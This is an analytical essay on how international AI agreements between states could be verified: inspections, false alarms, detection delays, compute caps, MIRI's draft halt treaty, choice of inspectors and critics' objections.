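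Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation if a state won't cooperate, as in nuclear nonproliferation. In Iraq that presumption led to the wrong conclusion, and it could do the same under an AI treaty. But if refusing had no consequences, every violator would refuse. A treaty could instead require a state that refuses one kind of access to offer another that would let inspectors settle the same question.

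A state may resist inspections to hide weakness as well as strength. Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces in the early 1930s partly because they would have revealed that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The naval treaties of the period avoided this problem because spies and newspapers could easily follow a battleship being built.

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst where the regulated object shares a building with other secrets. Frontier data centers fit this description. Moving any military work elsewhere would make them easier to inspect, but the other parties would then want to inspect the new site.

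In their model, monitoring can miss a cheat but never wrongly flags an honest state. This is also too favorable to AI, where dual use makes false alarms routine.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley takes the argument a step further. His central claim is that the familiar problems of verification feed one another in AI, so an improvement in one part can worsen another. The loop works like this:

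1. Better analysis software detects more violations, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data. Regular reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, for example.
2. The inspected state shares less data, partly because it fears what future software could extract from stored records.
3. With less data, the other side is less sure that the state is complying.
4. Domestic opponents of the treaty cite this doubt and demand a stricter standard. Meeting it takes more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of spying.

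The first two steps have support. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argued that new monitoring technology doesn't always make arms control easier, because states can use the same information to gain a military advantage. In AI, outsiders have estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site from its cooling units. Detailed power readings from inside would make that estimate more precise, even if the site broke no rule.

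The INF Treaty is evidence against a general version of the claim. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time and in any place, then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections at home. In the second round of talks, it proposed access to just one production facility. It also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman say that these changes and a Soviet reassessment of the risks made the treaty possible. The sensor was a technical improvement that made agreement easier by limiting what else inspectors learned.

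Researchers hope that cryptography can do the same for AI. Lawfare has described "privacy-preserving" computation as a possible answer to the secrecy of states and companies. In August 2026, Google and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, reported a trial in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini model without seeing its weights or showing Google the questions, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But Google took part willingly, and AVERI still had to trust it for part of the process. Two hostile governments would need a version that doesn't require such trust.

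The amount of information that leaves a site matters. If 1,000 data centers each reported a daily pass or fail, the reports would total about 46 kilobytes a year. They would reveal little beyond compliance, since honest sites would nearly always pass. But an inspector investigating a fail would ask for more detail, and that request could start Daley's loop.

So the claim is convincing for software that gets more out of raw data, but not for devices that reduce what an inspector sees. Daley himself proposes something similar to the second approach, called "filterability", which would let the inspected state check what a monitoring channel collected, kept and disclosed. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work for frontier computing against a hostile state. The evidence for the domestic half of the loop comes from nuclear history, because no rival governments have yet tried to verify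 an AI agreement.

### How much doubt is tolerable

Harack and colleagues list an uneven burden of proof among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. Finding one hidden cluster is enough to prove a breach, but no number of clean inspections can rule one out. Governments therefore have to decide how much doubt they can accept.

The nuclear test ban talks show how governments reach such a number. In early 1963 the talks were stuck between a Soviet offer of three inspections a year and an American demand for seven. The American figure had once been 20. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that this came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 events a year. The administration later regarded eight to ten inspections as enough to deter cheating, and President Kennedy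 was willing to consider six or even five. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from April 1963, described an offer believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

A rough calculation shows what was at stake. Suppose inspectors picked events at random from 100, and some of the events were secret tests:

| Inspections a year | Chance of inspecting a single secret test | Chance of inspecting at least one of ten |
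|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Inspectors would have done better than this by choosing the most suspicious events. But the table gives no reason to call seven safe and three unsafe. A government that feared a single test should have rejected both numbers, while one that feared only a long series might have accepted either.

Science did influence the number of inspections each side proposed. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* noted in March 1963 that advances in detecting tests from a distance had weakened the American case for inspections. Besides the gap between three and seven inspections, the two sides hadn't agreed on how inspections would work, and in July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew his offer of even two or three, as the US State Department's Office of the Historian recounts in *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He later wrote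 that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Britain had a similar fear about inspections 30 years earlier.

American officials disagreed about how reliable verification of a nuclear test ban had to be. Under Eisenhower, Secretary of State Christian Herter was willing to accept an "imperfect" system that would discourage cheating, while conservative Republican senators wanted an ironclad one. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, judged that the risk was greater without a test ban than with one. An AI treaty needs the same comparison, since governments that reject it because of a 30% chance of missing cheating would have no treaty limits at all.

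Governments have often accepted much more doubt. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a political choice. But many of those agreements may cover weapons that matter less to the parties than frontier AI does.

Panda and McKeon advise the designers of AI verification to avoid worst-case thinking and planning. They acknowledge that governments find this difficult when a technology could have grave consequences. American planners, for example, never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. The equivalent fears in AI are that a superintelligence will escape control or that an adversary will reach a decisive threshold first. Uncertainty about a rival's abilities can lead a government to make harmful choices, so an imperfect check may be valuable if it replaces some guesswork with evidence.

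Whether an imperfect check deters cheating depends on how much a violator could gain and lose. If a violator has a 30% chance of being caught, cheating is a bad bet when the loss from being caught is more than 2.3 times the gain from succeeding. If the chance is 82.5%, the loss only has to be more than about a fifth of the gain. Sanctions could plausibly outweigh a few months' commercial lead but not permanent military dominance, so a government that thinks AI offers such dominance has a rational argument for a much stricter standard.

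### From a suspicious finding to a penalty

Baker and colleagues set out five responses to an ambiguous finding, in roughly increasing severity:

1. **Ask for clarification.** A permanent commission of experts from both sides could resolve honest mistakes and misunderstandings.
2. **Investigate the suspicious area.** Inspectors could sample more chips, interview more staff or re-run more of the training at one site. The IAEA does something similar when it recounts all the nuclear material at a facility, which is slow and expensive. The burden also encourages operators to keep good records.
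3. **Use more intrusive methods.** The testing software could release more than a pass or fail, and people could examine the developer's files. The developer's own employees would go first, and foreign inspectors would see the code only if that failed.
4. **Pause the computers.** In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation.
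5. **Impose part of a penalty.** This would deter a state from committing many small violations, each too ambiguous to prove.

Daley adds that the parties should agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. His examples of graduated consequences are stricter inspections and loss of access to each other's markets.

Judging by the false alarm figures, the order matters because pausing sites after a single check would be expensive and would mostly affect lawful ones. At $2 an hour for each H100, pausing a site with 10,000 of them for two weeks would cost $6.7 million. Pausing all 204 sites that a single check flagged would cost about $1.4 billion, nearly all of it at lawful sites. Pausing only the 17 or so sites that at least two of three checks flagged would cost about $110 million, and almost a third of those sites would be violators.

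Partial penalties also risk punishing innocent states. If inspectors impose 30% of the penalty whenever they are 30% sure of a breach, they will punish an innocent state in seven out of ten such cases. That might be acceptable for a small fine or a temporary loss of privileges, but not for broad trade sanctions.

The early steps should probably start automatically, because governments hesitate to accuse each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections suggest this, since no government has ever requested one. If two independent alarms triggered a request for records, neither side would have to make a public accusation to get an answer.

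### Whether detection comes in time

Each step also gives a violator time to finish. Suppose a declared site submits its records every 30 days, testing them takes 10 days, clarification takes 14 and a focused investigation takes 30. Inspectors might then need 84 days to establish a breach that began just after the last report, and by then a forbidden 90-day training run would be six days from completion.

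Weekly reports would shorten this to 61 days. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of most methods rises about in proportion to their speed, so weekly reports would make routine checks roughly four times as expensive. They would still be too slow to stop a violator who used 64,000 H100s and finished in 45 days. To stop that run, inspectors would have to order a pause on day 31, after clarification but before the investigation, when they would be much less certain of a breach.

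Late detection can still be useful if the other parties can catch up. Suppose they have the chips and know-how ready, learn of the 90-day run on day 84, and immediately start an equivalent one. They would finish on day 174 and the violator on day 90, so the violator's lead would be 84 days, the same as the delay in detection.

Between the wars, a battleship took years to build, so rival naval powers could respond before it was finished. Whether 84 days is too long in AI is disputed. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by three to seven months, which suggests that leads of that length are common and temporary. But if the prohibited model doubled the speed of the violator's research, the violator would make 168 days' worth of progress before its rivals matched the original model, and the gap would keep growing.

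Copying the weights may take only hours, far less than any of these steps. Daley writes that detecting a run only after the violator has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants chips to report during training and inspectors to be able to challenge a suspicious run quickly. Baker and colleagues mention tamper-proof chips or server enclosures that would block prohibited computations. Detection speed would not matter for chips protected this way, but the violator could still use older chips without the protection.

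## Choosing treaty terms that can be verified

How much verification a treaty needs depends on what a state could gain by cheating, and that depends on the treaty's terms. If a treaty only requires advance notice of large training runs, a state that hides one gains only secrecy, because it could have done the same run openly. If the treaty bans the run, a state that does it anyway gains a model that its rival has agreed not to build. A 30% chance of detection might deter a state from hiding a permitted run but not from doing a banned one.

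### Reporting incidents and announcing training runs

The least demanding design is a duty to tell the other side about serious AI incidents, for example over the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September. Neither government has to give up any AI development, but each can verify little beyond incidents that harmed it or that its intelligence agencies learned of. The EU, the United States and China already have rules under which developers report on their own systems, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doesn't regard self-reporting as a substitute for outside oversight.

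Scher and colleagues at MIRI describe one way to build on such a channel. The United States and China would start by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. Later they would exchange confidential yearly lists of their most consequential AI systems. The lists would include each system's purpose, hardware and data center locations, but not its weights or algorithms.

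Requiring countries to announce large training runs goes further. In the version Daley analyzes, the two countries would declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation and ban runs of that size that were undeclared or unmonitored. Both could keep developing AI, but they would give up some ability to surprise each other. That trade makes sense only if neither expects a small lead to last.

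Inspectors would have to confirm the size of the declared runs and look for undeclared ones. Wasil and colleagues group their ten verification methods by how much cooperation they need. Some, such as satellite images, need little or none, while others need the suspected state's permission or special rules for hardware. A notice treaty could start with the methods that need the least cooperation, because states would gain little by cheating on it.

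The threshold would have to be chosen carefully, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a duty that applied only above that level would have given no warning of them. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover more models, but a violator could exceed it by running about 3,200 H100s for 90 days. At any threshold, the duty would miss stolen models and small amounts of retraining.

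### Evaluators inside companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei cites the precedent of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Another precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

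Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. As its own speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

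An evaluator inside the company could check such a waiting period by comparing the date a model finished training with the date researchers first used it. Satellites and power meters can't show either date. The law would have to define "finished", because otherwise a company could use a late checkpoint and say that training was continuing.

Embedded evaluators have a larger gap as a check between rival states, because they see only the companies that admit them and would miss a secret government project. An American company is unlikely to give a Chinese evaluator an employee's access, and the reverse is just as unlikely. If each country used its own evaluators and shared their findings, the other side would have to trust a report it couldn't check. China may not yet have a suitable counterpart. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine government, party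 and military bodies and expert networks with a stake in the matter, but finds no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks among them. Amodei treats coordination with China as a separate third step.

Karpf (2026) raises a separate, domestic objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A law would partly answer this objection, because a company couldn't then end the arrangement when it became inconvenient. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. But some of Karpf's concern would remain if the developer chose and paid the evaluator.

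### A cap on training compute

Under a cap, the parties give up models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Scher and Thiergart would ideally want international approval of a developer's documented case that its system is safe. They use a cap as a stand-in because they don't think the field understands AI safety well enough to write a rule requiring that approval.

Inspectors would have to account for the chip time at every large declared site and search for hidden sites. They can already count chips, visit sites and interview staff, but most methods for confirming what chips computed still need years of engineering. Even perfect accounting would not detect stolen weights, distillation or better algorithms.

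Capping an activity before it can be measured accurately can lead to disputes over compliance, as happened with nuclear testing. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but seismologists could estimate the size of a Soviet test only roughly. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and many seismologists replied that the estimates behind the accusations were too high. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed to take measurements at each other's test sites.

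Similarly, an inspector who estimates that an AI run used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but could be wrong by 25%, can't tell whether it exceeded a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. Negotiators can allow for this by setting the cap well below the level they consider dangerous, so that a small excess is less serious.

### The MIRI draft: a halt with monitored chips

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most demanding design. It would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. It has four main training rules:

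- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- A run below 10²² FLOP needs no approval.
- Anyone may train an existing model further, but with no more than 10²³ FLOP.

The main cap is lower than the amount of computation used to train some leading models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the cap in mid-2025. Many of them are public, so the draft has no provision for withdrawing them.

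**Chips.** Within 120 days, each state would have to place every group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s in a declared site. It would have to file a register of these chips, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had confirmed their destruction. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger center and use them remotely.

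The draft also requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Because the verification methods are immature, this clause could force many data centers to switch off chips from the start. Until the methods improve, the agency could instead require slow cables between the chips. Ordinary training needs much more communication between chips than inference does, so operators could still serve customers but would find training impractical. This restriction is less effective against training methods that need little communication.

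**Exceptions.** The international agency could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, even when a run exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP. Exceptions preserve valuable uses but make verification harder, because a permitted medical run of 10²⁵ FLOP would look much like a prohibited general one. Inspectors would have to check a run's data and purpose as well as its size. Military and intelligence data centers get no general exemption, but inspectors could rely more on automated methods there and have less physical access.

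A state would have to admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours, and each state would receive at most 20 a year. In the November version, the council that approves these inspections decides by consensus, and its only founding members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online version, instead has a council of 15 states that decides by majority. The November rule is probably easier for the two governments to accept, but it weakens inspections of the two countries where they matter most. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by having each country run its own verification effort and receive everything the agency learns.

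A false alarm would have severe consequences. The draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, it lets states respond with sabotage or military strikes. It requires credible evidence first and gives an accused state five days to explain itself, but the focused investigation assumed in the previous section would take 30 days.

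### Why the limit is 16 chips

The limit on unregistered clusters follows from the training cap. At 40% of the rate used throughout for an H100, 16 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

Scher and colleagues assume a more efficient violator, whose chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their peak rate, and run at 50% of that peak. This shortens the run to two years. In either case, breaking the cap with a lawful unregistered cluster would be slow.

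An appendix to the draft applies the same reasoning to the order in which inspectors would find existing clusters:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Authorities should have registered it by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

On this schedule, authorities would register each cluster by about the time it could finish a prohibited run. But the appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, while the treaty text requires states to declare them within 120 days. A state still searching in good faith could therefore be in breach.

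The 16-chip limit fits the main cap better than it fits the others. On the draft's assumptions, a cluster of that size could give an existing model 10²³ FLOP of further training in 72 days and pass the 10²² threshold for monitoring in about a week. Inspectors would have to rely on informants to detect either. Rahman's simulations also suggest that two such clusters working together could exceed the main cap within two years.

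A higher compute cap would allow a higher limit on cluster size. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, 1,600 H100s would take the same five years to reach it. Inspectors would have far fewer clusters to find, and each would be easier to detect.

### The designs compared

| Design | What inspectors must check | Checks available now | What escapes | What the parties give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Whether reports are true and complete | Victims' accounts, intelligence | Incidents that only the responsible state knows about | Some secrecy and reputation |
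| Notice of large runs | Size of declared runs, absence of others | Satellite images, chip sales records, informants | Smaller runs, stolen and retrained models | Surprise, details of their computing capacity |
| Evaluators in companies | Safety practices, internal use of models | Access to staff and records, where a company agrees | Secret state projects, companies that admit nobody | Trade secrets, some speed |
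| Cap on training compute | Use of all large clusters | Chip counts, site visits, rough accounting of chip time | Better algorithms, distillation, theft | Larger models |
| Halt with monitored chips | Location and use of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and research | Registers, cameras, switching chips off | Small clusters, retraining, hidden research | New frontier models, much research, control over chips |

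Violations of the terms lower in the table also do more harm to an honest party. If the other side hides an incident, the honest party loses some information, but if the other side secretly breaks a halt, the honest party may fall behind in the technology it feared most.

### One broad treaty or a narrow one

A broad treaty would regulate chips, data centers, data, research and models together, as MIRI's draft mostly does, while a narrow one would cover chips and data centers and leave data and know-how to national law.

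Inspectors can see and count most of what the narrow treaty regulates. The treaty also keeps unresolvable disputes, such as yearly accusations of secret research, from discrediting an accurate chip register. And it wouldn't require a government to give lists of its scientists to a rival.

Domestic law could fill part of the gap. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and test results. But the other side can't check how strictly a government applies its own laws, and that government could license research its rival had hoped to stop.

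The main argument for a broad treaty is that algorithms keep improving. Suppose a narrow treaty starts with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and a limit of 1,600 unregistered H100-equivalents. If the computation needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, the parties would have to divide both numbers by six every year to keep permitted models at the same level. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 16 chips, the numbers in MIRI's draft, after about two and a half years. If it fell threefold a year, they would get there in a little over four years. A narrow treaty therefore only postpones the hardest verification problems.

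That delay is still useful if the parties spend it developing better checks. Nuclear agreements also developed this way, with separate treaties for the IAEA, non-proliferation, and American and Soviet weapons. Even MIRI, in the online version of its draft, expects the contents to be divided among several treaties. Asia Society predicts a flexible set of arrangements between the United States and China, with political oversight and technical exchanges between expert bodies, which will take at least one or two years to emerge.

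### What a ban without inspectors achieves

A treaty could also ban something even if nobody can verify compliance. The best-known example is the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. It forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectorate. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

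The Biological Weapons Convention still has some effect. Nearly 190 states have joined it, and no government openly claims to have biological weapons. Members must also ban work on these weapons at home, which gives police and prosecutors a basis to act against private groups. A state that wants the weapons has to hide them, which makes it harder to recruit scientists, test the weapons or threaten anyone with them.

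The ban did not stop the Soviet Union from running a biological weapons program through Biopreparat, and it cannot clear a country that is wrongly accused. The US government has accused Russia and North Korea of having offensive programs, and no international inspectors can routinely visit their laboratories to check. The convention was also easier for the United States to accept because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969.

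Members negotiated a protocol in the 1990s to add verification, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefense and export controls, and notes that biotechnology's many lawful uses made those disputes harder to settle. Since then, members have relied on voluntary measures such as yearly reports, which many don't file.

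In an AI treaty, an unverified ban would suit acts that most governments already want to avoid, such as helping terrorists design a virus. It would suit a cap on training much less, because a state that complied could lose a great deal to one that didn't. The convention also shows the risk of signing first and hoping to add inspectors later.

### Who would inspect

Past treaties have used three kinds of inspectors: the parties themselves, a new organization created by the treaty, and an existing organization. At a research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared these for *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, using 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. They took the mechanisms from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre.

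In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. International organizations supplied the inspectors in only 4.9% of bilateral cases, compared with 47.4% of cases under multilateral treaties. These percentages are consistent with 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. One treaty can contain several mechanisms, so the 99 mechanisms aren't independent examples.

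Organizations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. But all ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, were in bilateral treaties. MIRI's draft would put both provisions in a treaty open to every country, which would be new.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organization for a multilateral AI treaty. The organization would mainly monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services continuously, and would inspect sites to follow up on anomalies. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. Because most single alarms would be false, an automatic request for records would be a safer first step.

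Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organization earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying $1 million to each of the 232 inspectors in Shavit's estimate would cost $232 million a year, about a quarter of the price of the 32,000 H100s needed for one forbidden training run. Governments could afford this, though it would exceed the pay scales of international organizations.

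The United States has rejected global control of AI, so a first agreement would probably be bilateral, with the parties inspecting each other. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, would need a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States, although it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

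Researchers from China and Western countries have begun to discuss verification methods together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 24, 2026) describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Of the checks discussed so far, embedded evaluators fit best under oversight, cryptographic proofs and re-runs under proof, and devices attached to chips or data centers under infrastructure. A treaty could combine them, for example by using evaluators until the hardware is ready. Shih and colleagues recommend first turning each political goal into a specific, checkable claim. For example, the goal of developing AI responsibly could become the claim that "this site trained no model above 10²⁵ FLOP this year".

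### The case that China would cheat

Some critics think better terms wouldn't help. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies comply while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore the rules. They say China also favors it because China is behind in models and chips, and slowing everyone else would help it catch up. They add that the side that obeys a research limit learns less about the technology than the side that breaks it.

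Dodge and Hochberg also consider meaningful verification against an adversary almost impossible. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief and plan a phishing attack, and an inspector would find no change in the inventory. According to a note in the article, Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of the authors. Dodge and Hochberg propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent.

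Unequal compliance is a serious concern, because American courts, journalists and whistleblowers would be more likely to expose a violation than their Chinese counterparts. This is a good reason to prefer terms that inspectors can check in the same way in both countries, such as chip counts.

Their historical examples, however, point to failures of enforcement rather than verification. They write that other governments knew about Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty but lacked the will to respond. The INF Treaty ended in 2019 after the United States had detected a Russian violation and failed to get Russia to reverse it. Better inspections would not have saved either treaty. A government that won't act on detected violations should not sign an AI treaty that depends on such action.

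The legal brief example applies to rules about use, which are hard to verify, but much less to a cap on training, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for months. Export controls depend on some of the same checks. Dodge and Hochberg want to control chips that are "already in the wild", which requires knowing where they are, and they acknowledge that smuggling and cloud rental have undermined the current controls.

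The RAND plan has six layers of checks, and the Oxford-led study by Harack and colleagues forecasts that data center rules will be verifiable within a few years. They answer the claim that verification is impossible, but not the claim about China's intentions. Both assume that engineers will build equipment that can withstand a hostile government. If the engineers succeed, China's intentions would matter less, because a state that planned to cheat would have to expect to be caught.

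### Whether there is time to build trust

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) doubts that verification can arrive soon enough. He quotes a June report in which Anthropic wrote that earlier verification systems, and the trust behind them, took decades to build, and added, "We don't have that long." Anthropic also described training runs as much easier to hide than missile silos. Goldstein adds that China is unlikely to cooperate, an obstacle Anthropic left out, but he still sees a case for attempting a collective effort.

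The objection about time is strongest against a cap or a halt. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly within about two years, as Goldstein thinks possible, even the Oxford-led timetable may be too slow. Less demanding designs need less preparation. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators within about two months of promising to, though the company was willing and the evaluators came from its own country. A notice treaty could begin with satellite images and sales records.

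Technical work can also build trust, so governments don't need to trust each other before it starts. Daley gives the example of the Group of Scientific Experts, which tested ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments had agreed on a complete test ban. Its methods later became part of that treaty's monitoring system, but the work took two decades. He wants an AI counterpart to work in short cycles, with companies, chip makers and independent scientists testing what each method detects and what secrets it reveals. IFP similarly recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop verification methods together. Such tests wouldn't require either government to limit its AI development, and they could start before the two governments agree on any treaty terms.
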